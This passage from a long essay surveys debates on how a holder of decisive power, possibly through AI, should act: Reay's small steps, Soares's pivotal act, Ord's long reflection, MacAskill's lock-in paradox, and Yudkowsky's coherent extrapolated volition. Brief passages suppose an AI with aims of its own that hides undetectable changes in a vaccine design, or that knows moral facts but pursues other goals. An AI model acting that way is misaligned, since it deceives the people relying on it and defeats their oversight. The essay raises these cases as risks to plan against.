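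This was no better, because the new rule compares risks only when two steps are exactly the same size, and wedrifid pointed out that they almost never are. Suppose one step has a 5% chance of making things worse and a slightly larger one has a 0.1% chance. Reay's rule still picks the smaller step. Instead, wedrifid suggested setting a maximum size, to guard against overconfidence, and then choosing the safest step below it. Reay agreed.

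Even in this form the rule has gaps. It is based only on how likely a step is to go wrong, not on how bad the result would be. A holder following it would choose a step with a 1% chance of killing everyone over one with a 2% chance of causing a week of traffic jams. The holder also compares each step only with the situation just before it, so a long series of small improvements could lead somewhere nobody would have chosen at the start. A government might add one camera to a city every day, each preventing a few crimes, and end up with total surveillance. A holder could reduce this danger by occasionally comparing the world with how it was at the beginning.

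A reader called TheOtherDave raised the more basic objection that small steps waste time in which people are dying if the holder's AI is trustworthy, and may not be cautious enough if it isn't.

Reay answered the objection that waiting wastes time by appealing to freedom. Someone who finds a perfect house and chooses to move there is better off than someone forced to move there by a well-meaning authority, and people might likewise prefer to reach a good future by their own decisions. Reay estimated that with seven billion people living 70 years each, about six million would die during a three-week delay. If we count each death as a whole lifetime lost, the delay takes an average of three weeks of life from every person alive. Reay reckoned that if half of humanity would give up six weeks of life each for a share in the decision, the benefit would equal the loss.

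TheOtherDave thought this left out what the AI could do for people who survived the delay. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it could extend the average life to a thousand years. Anyone who dies while waiting then loses an expected 500 years. At Reay's death rate, the three-week delay now costs about 21 weeks of life per person, seven times as much as before. (TheOtherDave's own figure was 260 weeks for a delay of six weeks, but it assumed a far higher death rate than the real one.)

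Reay also argued that the distant future matters much more than a short delay. If humanity spread to a million planets and lasted a million years, a 1% chance of making all those lives 1% better would be worth a hundred million times as much as one year on one planet. TheOtherDave replied that the same reasoning counts equally against waiting, because even a minute chance of losing the AI during the delay would then be a terrible risk. A huge future is therefore a reason to get the decision right, but the holder still has to find out whether waiting makes that more likely.

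They did agree on one quick precaution. The holder could spend the first ten minutes asking the AI how much it would achieve in the next three weeks if allowed to act. If the answer was very little, and the holder had good reason to believe it, the holder could go slowly with a clear conscience.

The appeal to freedom is a better argument for leaving people decisions of their own than for going slowly. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky observes that a human helper is unlikely to take over every part of a person's future that the person could have shaped, whereas a much more powerful helper might. But someone with decisive power could gradually take over every decision in people's lives, or could cure all infectious disease in a day and then leave everyone alone, and most people who care about their freedom would prefer the sudden cure.

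TheOtherDave's worry about an untrustworthy AI is harder to answer. Even if a holder asks only for a vaccine, an AI with aims of its own could hide something in the design that no human would find. Reay suggested starting with requests the AI could carry out without making itself more capable. That would help with a fairly weak system, but the AI in Cotton-Barratt's story has already planned the conquest of the world, so it can do a great deal of damage without becoming more capable. He says that one person questioning a single system may not be enough to get reliable advice, and he wants research on how to get it. Until that research succeeds, a holder who distrusts the AI would do better to use it only for work that people can check.

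### Becoming wiser first

Julian Morrison, commenting on the 2008 post, thought Hanson's advice amounted to admitting that human minds aren't up to the job. If so, he argued, whoever holds the power should hurry to improve their own mind, to avoid "tripping over your own omnipotent feet".

Wei Dai, another commenter, argued that the premise should be taken seriously because people evolved habits that work only in a limited range of circumstances, which doesn't include having unlimited power. A person's behaviour so far is consistent with infinitely many sets of values, which could imply completely different uses of that power. But this also suggests that greater intelligence might not be enough, because a more intelligent holder could work out what each set of values implied and still have to choose between them.

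A more direct problem with Morrison's conclusion is that rewriting one's own mind in a hurry is itself a sudden move. A reader called Houshalter asked whether someone's intelligence can be raised without changing their personality or values. If it can't, the change to their personality or values could easily be permanent. Cotton-Barratt wants the holder to become wiser, but he warns that untried methods could lead them "off the rails", and he gives them a year to find out what would help and start on it.

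In the meantime they could sleep, read, and argue with people who disagree with them. These methods are slow, but the mistakes they cause are usually easy to correct, since someone misled by a bad book can read a better one. A holder who didn't age could continue this way for centuries before needing to alter their brain.

Morrison, unlike Hanson, also proposed a stopping point, the stage at which the holder would know exactly what to do and any further improvement would only confirm it. There may be no such stage, or there may be several, with holders who improved in different ways becoming equally certain of different answers. Several people could test this by trying to become wiser separately and then comparing their conclusions. If they still disagreed about what human beings should become, the holder would have a reason to keep waiting on that question, but could proceed with the medical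 research.

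## The case for securing the world first and deciding later

Someone who gains decisive power in an emergency could use it to end the emergency, and then make no other lasting decision until people have had time to think. Supporters of this plan accept the argument for a pivotal act, but would give whoever carries it out no special say in what happens afterwards.

Nate Soares argued for this in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), when he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works. He expected that a small group would have to step in to stop AI from destroying the world, but he agreed that it would have no right to decide how the future goes. If the Romans had made their morals permanent 2,000 years ago, the world might still have slavery and gladiators. Soares thinks any modern society that made its own values permanent would make the same kind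 of mistake. He therefore thinks the group should remove the danger, then hand the question of what to do with the universe to "some healthy process" that leaves room for moral growth.

He was fairly optimistic about this second step, because once nobody can destroy the world tomorrow, people can take as long as they need. He also thought that a group competent enough to get through the danger would probably be sane enough not to impose its own morals, and that the researchers he knew already took this for granted. Both are weak evidence of how such a group would behave. Making a machine follow instructions is an engineering skill, and someone can be very good at it and still want to run the world. The researchers' restraint was also untested, since none of them had that power.

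One reader replied that no neutral process exists, and compared moral views to train lines in the San Francisco area. Several lines share a track as far as West Oakland and then go to different places, and nothing about the shared track shows which line is its natural continuation. Moral views may be similar. People agree about familiar cases, but different ways of extending their views to unfamiliar ones lead to different conclusions. Somebody has to choose the method, and their choice will reflect their own views. The reader thought this was fine as long as nobody claimed the process was neutral.

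A defender of Soares expected thoughtful people to converge on questions like whether slavery is wrong. They might never agree on the best ice cream flavor, but each could eat what they liked. This doesn't cover questions such as whether to create as many happy people as possible, which affect everyone and have no obvious answer. Hanson's 2008 point that a preference for a procedure is still somebody's preference therefore applies to Soares too. But someone with decisive power who sets up a process that later people can change imposes less on them than someone who chooses the outcome.

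### The acute risk period and the stable period

Rob Bensinger, who helped edit Soares's essay, explained the timing in a 2022 online discussion. The "acute risk period" lasts as long as somebody could destroy the world by building AI. The "stable period" begins when nobody can, and ends when humanity has worked out how to make the long-run future go well.

Bensinger separated ending the acute risk period from carrying out CEV because he thought they needed very different kinds of AI. To end the acute risk period, a holder needs an AI that can carry out a limited physical task without disaster. His benchmark was to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate. An AI that could safely carry out CEV would be much harder to build, and he expected people to need decades of experience with working systems first.

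His opponent in the discussion thought the plan relied on flawed humans controlling superhuman AI for years without misusing it. They would be a kind of world government, constantly tempted to use the AI for things unrelated to safety. Banning one technology, such as specialised chips, would not protect the world forever, because people can build computers in other ways.

Bensinger answered that a group that went straight to a final plan for the future would take just as much control of the world and have less time to choose a direction. He saw no reason to think that waiting three more years would be riskier than using an untested theory immediately. His plan would also allow people to use the theory early if it turned out to be easy. This is a good answer for a wait of three years, but it is less convincing for one of three centuries, during which control would pass to people the original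 group had never met.

### How long to think

The philosopher Toby Ord proposes a much longer wait in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He divides humanity's future into three phases. In the first, people reach "existential security", where the risk of extinction or permanent ruin is low and stays low. In the second, the "long reflection", they work out what kind of future would be best. In the third, they set about achieving it.

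*Reading List Preview* (2022), a blog post, quotes Ord's account of what the reflection is for. He hopes it will lead to a final answer, which might be a moral truth or what people would agree on after an ideal process of thought. If they can't agree, he thinks they should look for the best compromise, such as dividing the galaxies between different outlooks. Before each bold step that may be irreversible, such as re-engineering human biology, he asks only that people be confident enough of the broad shape of what they want, not certain of every detail.

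Ord guessed that this reflection would be worth "centuries (or more)". The philosopher William MacAskill suggested longer periods in interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020). In one, he imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another he spoke of perhaps a million years. He compared this to the time a person should spend thinking before choosing a career. If civilisation lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is 0.001% of that, and the same share of an eighty-year life is about seven hours. Bensinger thought that even Ord's figure was far too long. He believed that people running as fast computer simulations of human brains could finish the thinking in a few calendar years.

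A longer reflection needs a much safer world. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 each year, the total risk is about 0.1% over ten years, nearly 10% over a thousand years and 63% over 10,000 years. To have a 90% chance of getting through a million years, people would have to reduce the annual risk to about 1 in 10 million. Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, or roughly 1 in 550 per year.

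It is also unclear who would take part in a long reflection. Ord compares it to the Renaissance, but *Reading List Preview* points out that most people alive during the Renaissance were not involved in it. The people who chose to join a long reflection would be unusually reflective, and after a few centuries they might decide that anyone who still disagreed with them hadn't thought hard enough. A holder who picked the participants could easily make this worse.

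Lukas Gloor doubts the usual argument for keeping options open, which is that later generations will be wiser, so the present one should make sure they exist and leave the hard questions to them. He replies that this helps only if careful and well-meaning people are in charge later, and such people would avoid most of the terrible outcomes anyway. He expects most future suffering to come from events that pass a point of no return before such people get control. Someone with decisive power who shares this worry would have to prevent outcomes such as a permanent slave state as well as extinction, and so would need some moral views before the reflection began.

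### Hanson's attack

In October 2021, Hanson called the long reflection a terrible idea. He argued that small choices in many places tend to go the same way because the people making them have similar desires and expectations. Within a few decades, these choices can add up to a change so broad that reversing it would be enormously expensive, even if it were possible in principle. For example, fifty years of separate decisions about roads, houses and shops left most Americans needing a car to buy food. Nobody chose that outcome in 1920, and it would be very expensive to undo.

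Somebody would have to supervise much of ordinary life to prevent this kind of change for centuries. That would take far more power than preventing nuclear wars and pandemics, which are rare and easy to recognise. Hanson said anything able to prevent such change would deserve the name "world government".

He also expected that people would get used to a static world devoted to discussing values during the pause, and that many would come to think it was the right way to live. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal, and the pause might last forever.

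The plan needs a world government, which is less of an obstacle for someone who already has decisive power, because they more or less have one. But the danger of a permanent pause is greater, since one person might hold the veto.

Supporters of the idea replied that a period of reflection needn't stop most kinds of change. One suggested that people could still make changes that were very hard to reverse, as long as they avoided changes that were impossible to reverse even in principle. Hanson answered that reversibility is a matter of cost, and that if no cost is too high, hardly anything short of extinction is irreversible, so a ban worded this way would allow almost everything.

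That is a fair criticism of the wording, but a holder could replace the general test with a list of actions to avoid, which might include sending settlers to other stars, adopting a constitution that nobody can amend, and building machines to enforce one set of values forever. This is closer to what Ord had in mind, since he wanted as few binding international rules as possible and warned that a world with a single point of control might be more dangerous. *For A Deep Reflection* (2026), an essay by a colleague of MacAskill's at the research group Forethought, reports that Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact proposal, and agrees that nobody could freeze progress for a thousand years.

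Some items would be much harder to keep on the list than others. A commenter on Hanson's argument gave the example of ageing. A society that pays for research into Alzheimer's disease is very unlikely to keep a ban on living past 120 for the next few thousand years, because almost everyone would want to break it. Travel to other stars is easier to delay because, for now, it is expensive and does little for the people paying for it.

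Even a well-chosen list would not answer all of Hanson's argument. Language, religion and family life would keep changing, and after 500 years the people reflecting would have values that nobody had planned. Soares would probably call some of this moral progress. But if unplanned change can be progress, it is harder to explain why people should delay settling space until they have finished reflecting.

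### Decisions that cannot wait

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Felix Stocker argues that the two stages are in the wrong order. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war, he says, might require a global government or a single country with all the nuclear weapons. MacAskill also hopes that the people reflecting might have enhanced minds. But whether to have a world government and whether to alter human beings are among the most important questions that a long reflection would consider, and people would have answered both before it started.

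*Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that it may not make sense to treat securing the world and deciding its future as separate stages, because people face at every point trade-offs between safety and keeping options open. This seems true of real politics. Someone with decisive power can still try to choose the safety measure that leaves the most options open. Inspecting every large computing centre would leave more options open than abolishing national governments, even if both would prevent the same disaster.

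Stocker also expects somebody to break the agreement. If a group could gain more by being first to explore the galaxy than it would lose by skipping the rest of the reflection, it would have a selfish reason to leave early. Everyone else would know this and have less reason to wait, since the reflection would probably fail anyway. Stocker thinks that only authoritarian institutions could prevent this.

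A holder of decisive power could stop anyone from leaving, so the agreement wouldn't collapse this way. But somebody would have to keep that power for as long as the reflection lasted. This is a problem for Soares's plan to hand the future to a healthy process. The process must be able to enforce its own rules, or the first group to defy it will win. But giving it that ability means handing over decisive power along with the decision about the future, so the outcome depends on who runs the process.

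Stocker also doubts that there is a single answer to find. He draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some good ways of life exclude each other. For example, no city could have had both the virtues of Athens, where citizens took part widely in politics, and those of Sparta, which had kings and compulsory military service. Ord's compromise between outlooks allows for this. Stocker's last question is harder for Ord to answer. He asks why people would ever want to stop if they really could spend 10,000 years happily doing philosophy together.

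### Thinking in a protected world

Another critic argued that a long pause in material progress would make people worse at moral thinking. In war, trade and engineering, people who misunderstand the world tend to suffer for it. A company that misjudges its customers, for example, loses money. Without that pressure, ideas can spread because they are fun to believe or because they impress other people. And if the economy stops growing, nobody can get richer except at someone else's expense, so people have more reason to use moral arguments as weapons.

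The critic mentioned Japan, which largely closed itself to foreigners from the 1630s to the 1850s and, as far as they knew, made no great advance as a result. But the Japanese surgeon Hanaoka Seishū removed a breast tumour under general anaesthesia in 1804, about forty years before Western surgeons began to use ether. Hanaoka had studied some Dutch medicine as well as Chinese, however, so even this example suggests that contact with outsiders is useful.

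Moral correction often comes from outsiders too. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that one person in a room, or even several hundred like-minded people in a conference centre, would be very unlikely to arrive at the final theory of ethics. A commenter on the case against pausing added that people often become serious about morality because something terrible is happening. If somebody had already dealt with the emergencies, fewer people might care enough to do the moral thinking.

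These are good reasons against reflecting in seclusion, but they don't show that competition teaches people right from wrong. Winning a war shows only that a country can fight. In the comments on *decoupling deliberation from competition*, one participant wanted to give everyone secure property and a good standard of living, so that they could think without having to defend themselves. The other feared that groups would decline without competitors. The first replied that there was little evidence of decline that was both widespread and permanent.

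Most of this criticism disappears if growth continues during the reflection. The critic went further and proposed settling the galaxy at the same time, and a reader of *For A Deep Reflection* also favoured reflecting and expanding in parallel. But people on Earth can correct a bad law much more easily than they can recall a fleet, because a starship's crew could ignore a radio message even if it overtook them.

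### A shorter reflection

Many of these objections depend on the reflection lasting for centuries. Soares says in a footnote that a short reflection is better than a long one if the short one is enough, and that simulated people or trustworthy AI could do much of the work quickly. *For A Deep Reflection* calls this a "deep reflection" and argues that people might achieve more in a few years with AI's help than in a thousand years without it.

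The same essay argues that even a few years of delay would be worthwhile. Two leading theories about population have different implications for a world full of barely happy people. Under totalism, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's welfare. Under a critical-level theory, a life adds value only if its welfare is above some threshold, and subtracts value if it is below. Suppose the threshold is 2 and somebody creates a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each. A totalist would count this as a gain of a trillion units, and a critical-level theorist would count it as a loss of a trillion. A holder of decisive power who chose the wrong theory and acted on it across the galaxy could make the world enormously worse while trying to improve it.

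Stocker considers an extreme version of the speed argument. By one estimate, all the human brains that have ever existed have performed about 10^36 operations, and a planet-sized computer could perform 10^42 per second. It could repeat the whole history of human thought in a millionth of a second. Stocker replies that somebody would still have to build the computer safely, so the question of what to do first would remain. Its builders would also have to decide what sort of thinking it should do.

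Speed helps with some kinds of thinking more than others. A fast mind can check a long argument in an instant, but learning how children turn out under a new way of raising them takes about twenty years. Simulating the children too could shorten the wait, but it would raise a moral question about experimenting on them. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* made the related point that each step of reasoning may contain a mistake, so a long chain of steps that nobody tests against the world is likely to reach a wrong conclusion.

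If machines do most of the thinking, people also have to decide whether to accept the results. In one of the interviews that MichaelA collected, MacAskill called it reckless to tell obedient AIs to find out what is right and then do it. He wanted them to supply arguments and perhaps new experiences, while humans made the final judgement, at least at first. That would be slower, because humans would have to understand the arguments. In a three-year reflection, the AIs might finish their thinking in a month, and people might spend the rest of the time trying to follow it.

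### The lock-in paradox

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox" in which people may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent anyone from locking in the world's values for good. He argues, in a passage quoted in Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), that if nobody made any rules, the cultures with the greatest military power would eventually suppress the others, and whoever was best at winning would shape the future. MacAskill therefore wants to protect free speech and political experiments, and considers international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous.

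This is coherent. A rule that guarantees elections every four years stops voters from electing somebody for life, but leaves them free to change almost everything else. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes MacAskill as saying that if some values are going to be locked in anyway, they should be open-minded and "morally exploratory". The reviewer thinks he gives too little weight to conscience. That criticism is relevant here because someone who believes that God has already revealed how to live may see a duty to keep exploring forever as a permanent defeat.

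Hanson mainly objects that MacAskill ignores the risk from his own remedy. Values could become fixed because a single power takes over, or because competition slowly selects the ones that survive best. A central authority strong enough to hold back that competition would make a takeover by a single power more likely. Hanson guesses that values would converge much faster under such an authority than if competition continued. He also doubts that AI would keep values stable just because it is immortal, since firms and nations can also last indefinitely and their values change a great deal.

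The proposed limit on population shows how a rule meant to keep options open could become oppressive. A country near its limit would have to turn away migrants or control births. Turning away migrants would restrict free migration, which is one of MacAskill's ways of finding out which societies are better to live in. Someone with decisive power would do better to forbid conquest directly than to forbid countries from growing large enough to attempt it.

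MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, lists "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep options open. An agreement not to settle other stars could expire after thirty years unless people renewed it. This answers Hanson's worry about the veto, because a small group could no longer prolong the pause by blocking a decision to end it. The group could still end the pause by blocking its renewal, so the parties would have to decide whether they were more afraid of ending it too early or too late.

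*Better Futures* also argues that securing the world would capture only a small part of the value at stake. MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century, and that if it survives, the future will be 10% as good as it could be. Removing all the risk to survival would then add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best possible value. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. The ratio depends heavily on the 10% guess. If that figure were 50%, the ratio would fall to 4.

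MacAskill thinks it would be a great mistake to commit now to any particular vision of the future. He proposes aiming instead for "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society can steer itself towards a very good outcome, whatever that turns out to be. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he compares this to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before they choose a route. He now treats the long reflection as only one version of viatopia, and says it may not need to last long in calendar time.

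Forethought contrasts securing the world first with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, as in Douglas Reay's rule of small, safe steps. MacAskill thinks the one-at-a-time approach gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. Someone with decisive power might have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to make the world safer, and would need some idea of the future they were aiming for.

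His exact definition, though, counts a society as a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, which he sets at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If extinction counts as zero, a society with a 50% chance of the best outcome and a 50% chance of extinction would qualify, but few people would consider it a safe place to stop and think. His informal description, which includes very low risk of catastrophe and many surviving moral outlooks, is more useful to someone with decisive power than this threshold.

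### Hanson in 2008 and 2021

In 2008 Hanson told the owner of the ring to think very carefully before doing anything, and in 2021 he attacked the long reflection, a plan for humanity to do much the same. These positions are less contradictory than they look, because a long reflection requires billions of people to hold back and somebody strong enough to make them. One person can put off using a power without disrupting anyone else's life.

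He never objected to careful thought itself. In 2021 he accepted that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to consider especially important actions. In 2022, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he said that more deliberation probably wouldn't hurt, though he doubted that expert deliberation had done much to change people's values so far. That doubt is slightly in tension with his plan to spend the first days of unlimited power consulting advisers. But good advisers could still prevent practical mistakes, even if they never changed the power holder's mind about what matters.

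His own argument about small choices creates a larger difficulty. If he is right, other people will make many irreversible changes while the holder spends fifty years thinking. Preventing those changes would mean running the kind of regime he warned about. He might accept them, since he told one critic that he would prefer an unregulated future of competing simulated minds to endless reflection. But if unplanned change is good enough to leave alone for fifty years, the holder needs another reason to use the power at all.

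His two positions fit together best if "no sudden moves" is advice for a few years. In ordinary times, not much would become irreversible during such a short pause, and people wouldn't have time to grow attached to it. But if AI made technology advance ten times as fast, a great deal could become permanent in those few years, and the holder would have to slow the technology down or speed up some of the thinking to match.

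## The case for taking advice or handing the decision on

Someone with decisive power who waits still has to decide who will do the thinking and whose conclusion will count. Hanson would have found some advisers and listened to them. That is one kind of deference, which means letting another person, group, procedure or machine make the decision, or treating its judgement as better than one's own.

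"Deferring" can mean three different things. Someone with decisive power can listen to advisers and then decide. They can give the decision to a person or a body, such as a council, and carry out whatever is chosen. Or they can hand it to a procedure for working out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

A holder who keeps decisive power will find it hard to give a council the decision. In 1997 the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates, but the government still chose the inflation target and could take back control of rates by changing the law. A holder who can overrule the council on anything important has only asked it for advice, and giving up that ability means giving up decisive power.

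Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, suggested a middle course for the makers of a powerful AI, who could stop it but not direct it: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Similarly, a holder could be allowed to reject a council's plans but not amend them. But a holder who rejected every plan until the council proposed the one they wanted would still be directing the outcome. Yudkowsky saw the same danger for his programmers and allowed them about three attempts.

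### Choosing advisers

Nobody knows enough about epidemics, banking and the customs of two hundred countries to run the world alone. Advisers can also notice mistakes that the holder can't see. If nine advisers each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 90% of the time. But when most people share a prejudice, a majority can be less reliable than a single adviser. If each of the nine has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right just 27% of the time. Nine educated Romans would probably all have been wrong about slavery, and consulting more of them would not have helped.

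In 2008 Yudkowsky warned that someone who leaves the decision to others is still responsible for the consequences of doing so. A holder of power who admires economists will get economists' advice. They could ask somebody else to choose the advisers, but then they would have to choose that person, and so on.

Recognising a good adviser usually takes less wisdom than giving the advice, so this regress is usually not vicious. A patient who could not perform an operation can still find out how many of a surgeon's patients survived. Moral advice has no such record, because nobody can count how often a philosopher has been right about questions like the ideal size of the population. But the holder of power can still see whether an adviser admits mistakes and describes opponents' views fairly.

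Yudkowsky considered a similar problem when a reader suggested giving extra weight to the wisest people. He replied that it makes no sense to ask how you would define wisdom if you were wiser, because the question is circular. But you can ask how you would define it if you knew more and thought faster, and then ask that improved version of yourself the same question. A holder can do this slowly by choosing advisers, learning from them, and then choosing better ones.

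So the regress stops at the holder's present judgement, which they can improve but can't delegate. The regress can still go badly, even though it isn't vicious. A holder who starts out believing that wisdom means agreeing with a certain prophet will appoint the prophet's followers, who will confirm the choice in every later round.

One remedy is to ask people for advice that can't favour them. Herodotus tells how the Greek commanders, after defeating the Persian fleet at Salamis in 480 BC, voted on which of them deserved the first and second prizes. Each put himself first, but most put Themistocles second. Their second votes were much better evidence of who deserved to win than their first. Someone with decisive power could ask rival experts whom they would trust other than themselves and their friends.

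Yudkowsky had a similar rule. He would delete people's names from any advice they gave him before he read it, so nobody could usefully tell him to hand them the world. He also imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligent AI and were sincerely afraid of ruining the future. He asked what advice he would give them, and decided to follow it himself. It would be pointless for him to tell them to give up their religion, or for them to tell him to adopt it. Each side could only give the other more general advice, such as not to trust the opinions one happens to hold today. This is a good way to find rules that opponents could share, but it works only on people who suspect they may be badly wrong.

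### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky thought the al-Qaeda programmers would end up advising him to do something like CEV. He explains the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B, so in an obvious sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this Fred's "volition". An AI carrying out CEV would estimate what everyone alive would want in this sense, and act where their wishes agreed.

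The AI would predict what people would want after four changes. They would know more, as Fred would if he looked inside both boxes. They would think faster, and could spot a simple plan that would otherwise take them another week to find. They would be more like the people they wish they were. If Fred hates Steve and wants to kill him, but hopes one day to stop hating anybody, the AI would leave the murder out of its prediction. People would also have "grown up farther together", because they change their minds by living and arguing with others, and someone thinking alone in a padded cell might reach very different conclusions.

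These predictions become less reliable the further they go, and Yudkowsky gives three reasons for caution. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is. "Muddle" is how far a person's wishes contradict each other, as with someone who would complain whether or not they got a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would accept box B at once, but he might find the wishes of a far more intelligent Fred incomprehensible.

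A human holder should not try to guess people's considered wishes. Yudkowsky thinks that even a helpful friend should go no further than the other person would readily agree to, because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too keen to interfere for the other person's good. He wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to be following someone's volition while that person protested. CEV is therefore a plan only for a holder with a machine that can predict people's considered wishes much better than other people can.

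The more people's wishes agree, the more the AI may do. Strong and settled wishes count for more, so a mild, confused preference held by 60% of humanity could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that already exist.

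Where people's wishes don't converge, the AI leaves the matter open and waits for them to decide. If they hardly converge on anything, it should fail visibly and safely. Yudkowsky accepts that there may be nothing humanity can be said to want, and thinks that forcing an answer would defeat the purpose. But he expected a good deal of agreement, partly because hatreds cancel out. Indians who hate Pakistan and Pakistanis who hate India want opposite things, while the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. Even so, two people who love everyone can disagree about how many people there should be.

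CEV is only meant to be a first step. People would use it to choose what replaces it, which might be a legislature, a different AI or nothing at all. While revising the paper, Yudkowsky decided that even the rules about agreement might not belong in this first step. He reasoned that if people must compromise to change the rules, they will find it almost impossible to remove the requirement to compromise.

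### What a majority might want

A system that lets a strong majority rewrite everything leaves minorities unprotected. Yudkowsky describes a scenario he calls a real possibility, in which only 20% of people care about kindness, even after extrapolation. The other 80% might let anyone with enough computing power create and torture conscious beings, or exclude the 20% from the process altogether.

He still refuses to write a bill of rights into the first step. He says that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and he wouldn't want the al-Qaeda programmers to write down theirs. Instead he considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only say yes or no. The job would be difficult, because many Americans of 1800, shown the country as it was in 2000, would have been so horrified by interracial marriage that they might have said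 no.

A ban on creating beings in order to torture them seems unlikely to be one of the three mistakes. A holder could add that ban and leave everything else to the procedure. But it is hard to know when to stop, since each extra rule replaces a little more of what people would want with what the holder wants.

Another way to protect minorities would be to give each person their own wish instead of looking for a common one. Yudkowsky objected that this would be irreversible. A collective process could later let everybody go their own way, but individuals who each controlled only their own affairs could not rewrite the rules for how they affect one another. It would also give strange results for babies, because a six-month-old has no idea of growing up into an adult human, and an AI that extrapolated only the baby's own wishes might turn it into something else.

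The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer raises a different problem with instructing a superintelligent AI. It will probably have options that humans could never have thought of, and human concepts may fit them badly. Nobody can give an example, because describing such an option would require thinking of it. A defender of CEV can reply that people who knew more would have better concepts. But the more Fred has to learn before he can understand the choice, the less he resembles the man who asked for the diamond, and the less reason that man has to regard the answer as his own.

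### Deferring to a wiser successor

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave a more general argument for leaving the decision to something wiser. A superintelligent AI would probably have truer beliefs than humans on most subjects, so humans should defer to its opinion where they can. He applied this to choosing values as well as to questions of fact. People who gave an AI a fixed list of values would probably include their own mistakes. They could instead describe in general terms what they were looking for and let the AI work out what fits the description. Bostrom calls this "indirect normativity", and CEV is one version of it.

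Another version would tell the AI to do whatever is morally right. That avoids deciding whose wishes count, but Bostrom pointed out that people might hate the result. If the right thing were to create as much pleasure as possible, the AI might break up human bodies and use the material for something that felt pleasure more efficiently. He therefore also considered an AI that would do what people would want, as long as it was morally permissible.

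The argument is convincing about facts but less so about values. A holder who wants to end malaria should listen to whoever knows most about mosquitoes. But greater intelligence leads to truer beliefs only where there is something to be right about. If there are no moral facts apart from what people care about, the AI may be much better than humans at finding out what humans care about, but its own values have no special authority. Even if there are moral facts, the AI might know them and not be motivated by them, so the holder has to weigh the AI's better judgement against the risk that it has other goals.

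### Whether any procedure is neutral

Soares wanted to pass the future on to a healthy process, and thought that if the process was good enough, it shouldn't matter who started it. In a footnote to *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future*, he guessed that running CEV on him alone would lead to much the same result as running it on everyone, perhaps because his extrapolated self would decide to run it on everyone. He may be right about himself, but someone with decisive power can't use this guess as a test, because almost anyone with a good opinion of themselves would expect to pass.

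The critic who compared moral views to diverging train lines argued that people can judge a method of reflection only by their own preferences about how to reflect. There are also many ways to carry out CEV on the same people. The programmers would have to decide what to teach the imagined people and in what order, and someone who reads Marx before Adam Smith may end up with different politics from someone who reads Smith first. If the AI exposed the imagined people to extreme or specially designed experiences, they might reach conclusions that nobody today would accept.

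Soares's defender admitted that even a phrase like "know more" involves values. But Soares had asked only for a procedure that didn't favour whoever ran it over other people, not for one free of human values. The defender guessed that few or none of the arbitrary choices would affect the answers to high-stakes moral questions, because human brains are very similar, people with different values can trade, and the universe has room for many ways of life.

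The defender also expected people to give up false beliefs as they learned more. A Catholic and a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, have very different ideas of a perfect world, but the defender thought Catholicism was false and that a Catholic who reflected properly would abandon it. Many Catholics would expect reflection to lead the utilitarian to the Church. Programmers who share the defender's view may take the Catholic's loss of faith as a sign that the procedure is working and the utilitarian's conversion as a sign of an error. This could introduce the bias that the critic worried about.

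Another reader thought the critic had dismissed moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, too quickly. On one version of it, "good" works rather like "tiger". People found out what tigers are by studying them, not by consulting their own preferences. If goodness is also a cluster of features in the world, there could be a neutral way to investigate it, and people's views might converge as they learned more. The critic answered that even by "tiger" people don't mean exactly the same thing. Their meanings are similar enough for them to understand each other, but that doesn't make the exact middle of those meanings the correct one.

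The critic is right that no procedure is strictly neutral. Yudkowsky said much the same in 2004: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He accepted that different starting points might lead to different final procedures, each the best by its own standard, and he didn't mind much as long as people ended up with a nice place to live. But a procedure can be biased without favouring its author. Giving everybody equal weight is a moral choice, but people who disagree with the holder about religion or politics can accept it more easily than a world designed around the holder's beliefs.

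### How far considered values would agree

If people's considered values are close together, the choice of procedure won't matter very much. But in *Better Futures*, MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue that few possible futures are nearly ideal, and that future people are unlikely to home in on one. They also consider the possibility that only some people find the right moral view and then bargain with everyone else. If a nearly ideal future is as hard to reach as they think, a holder can't assume that any reasonable procedure will lead to one.

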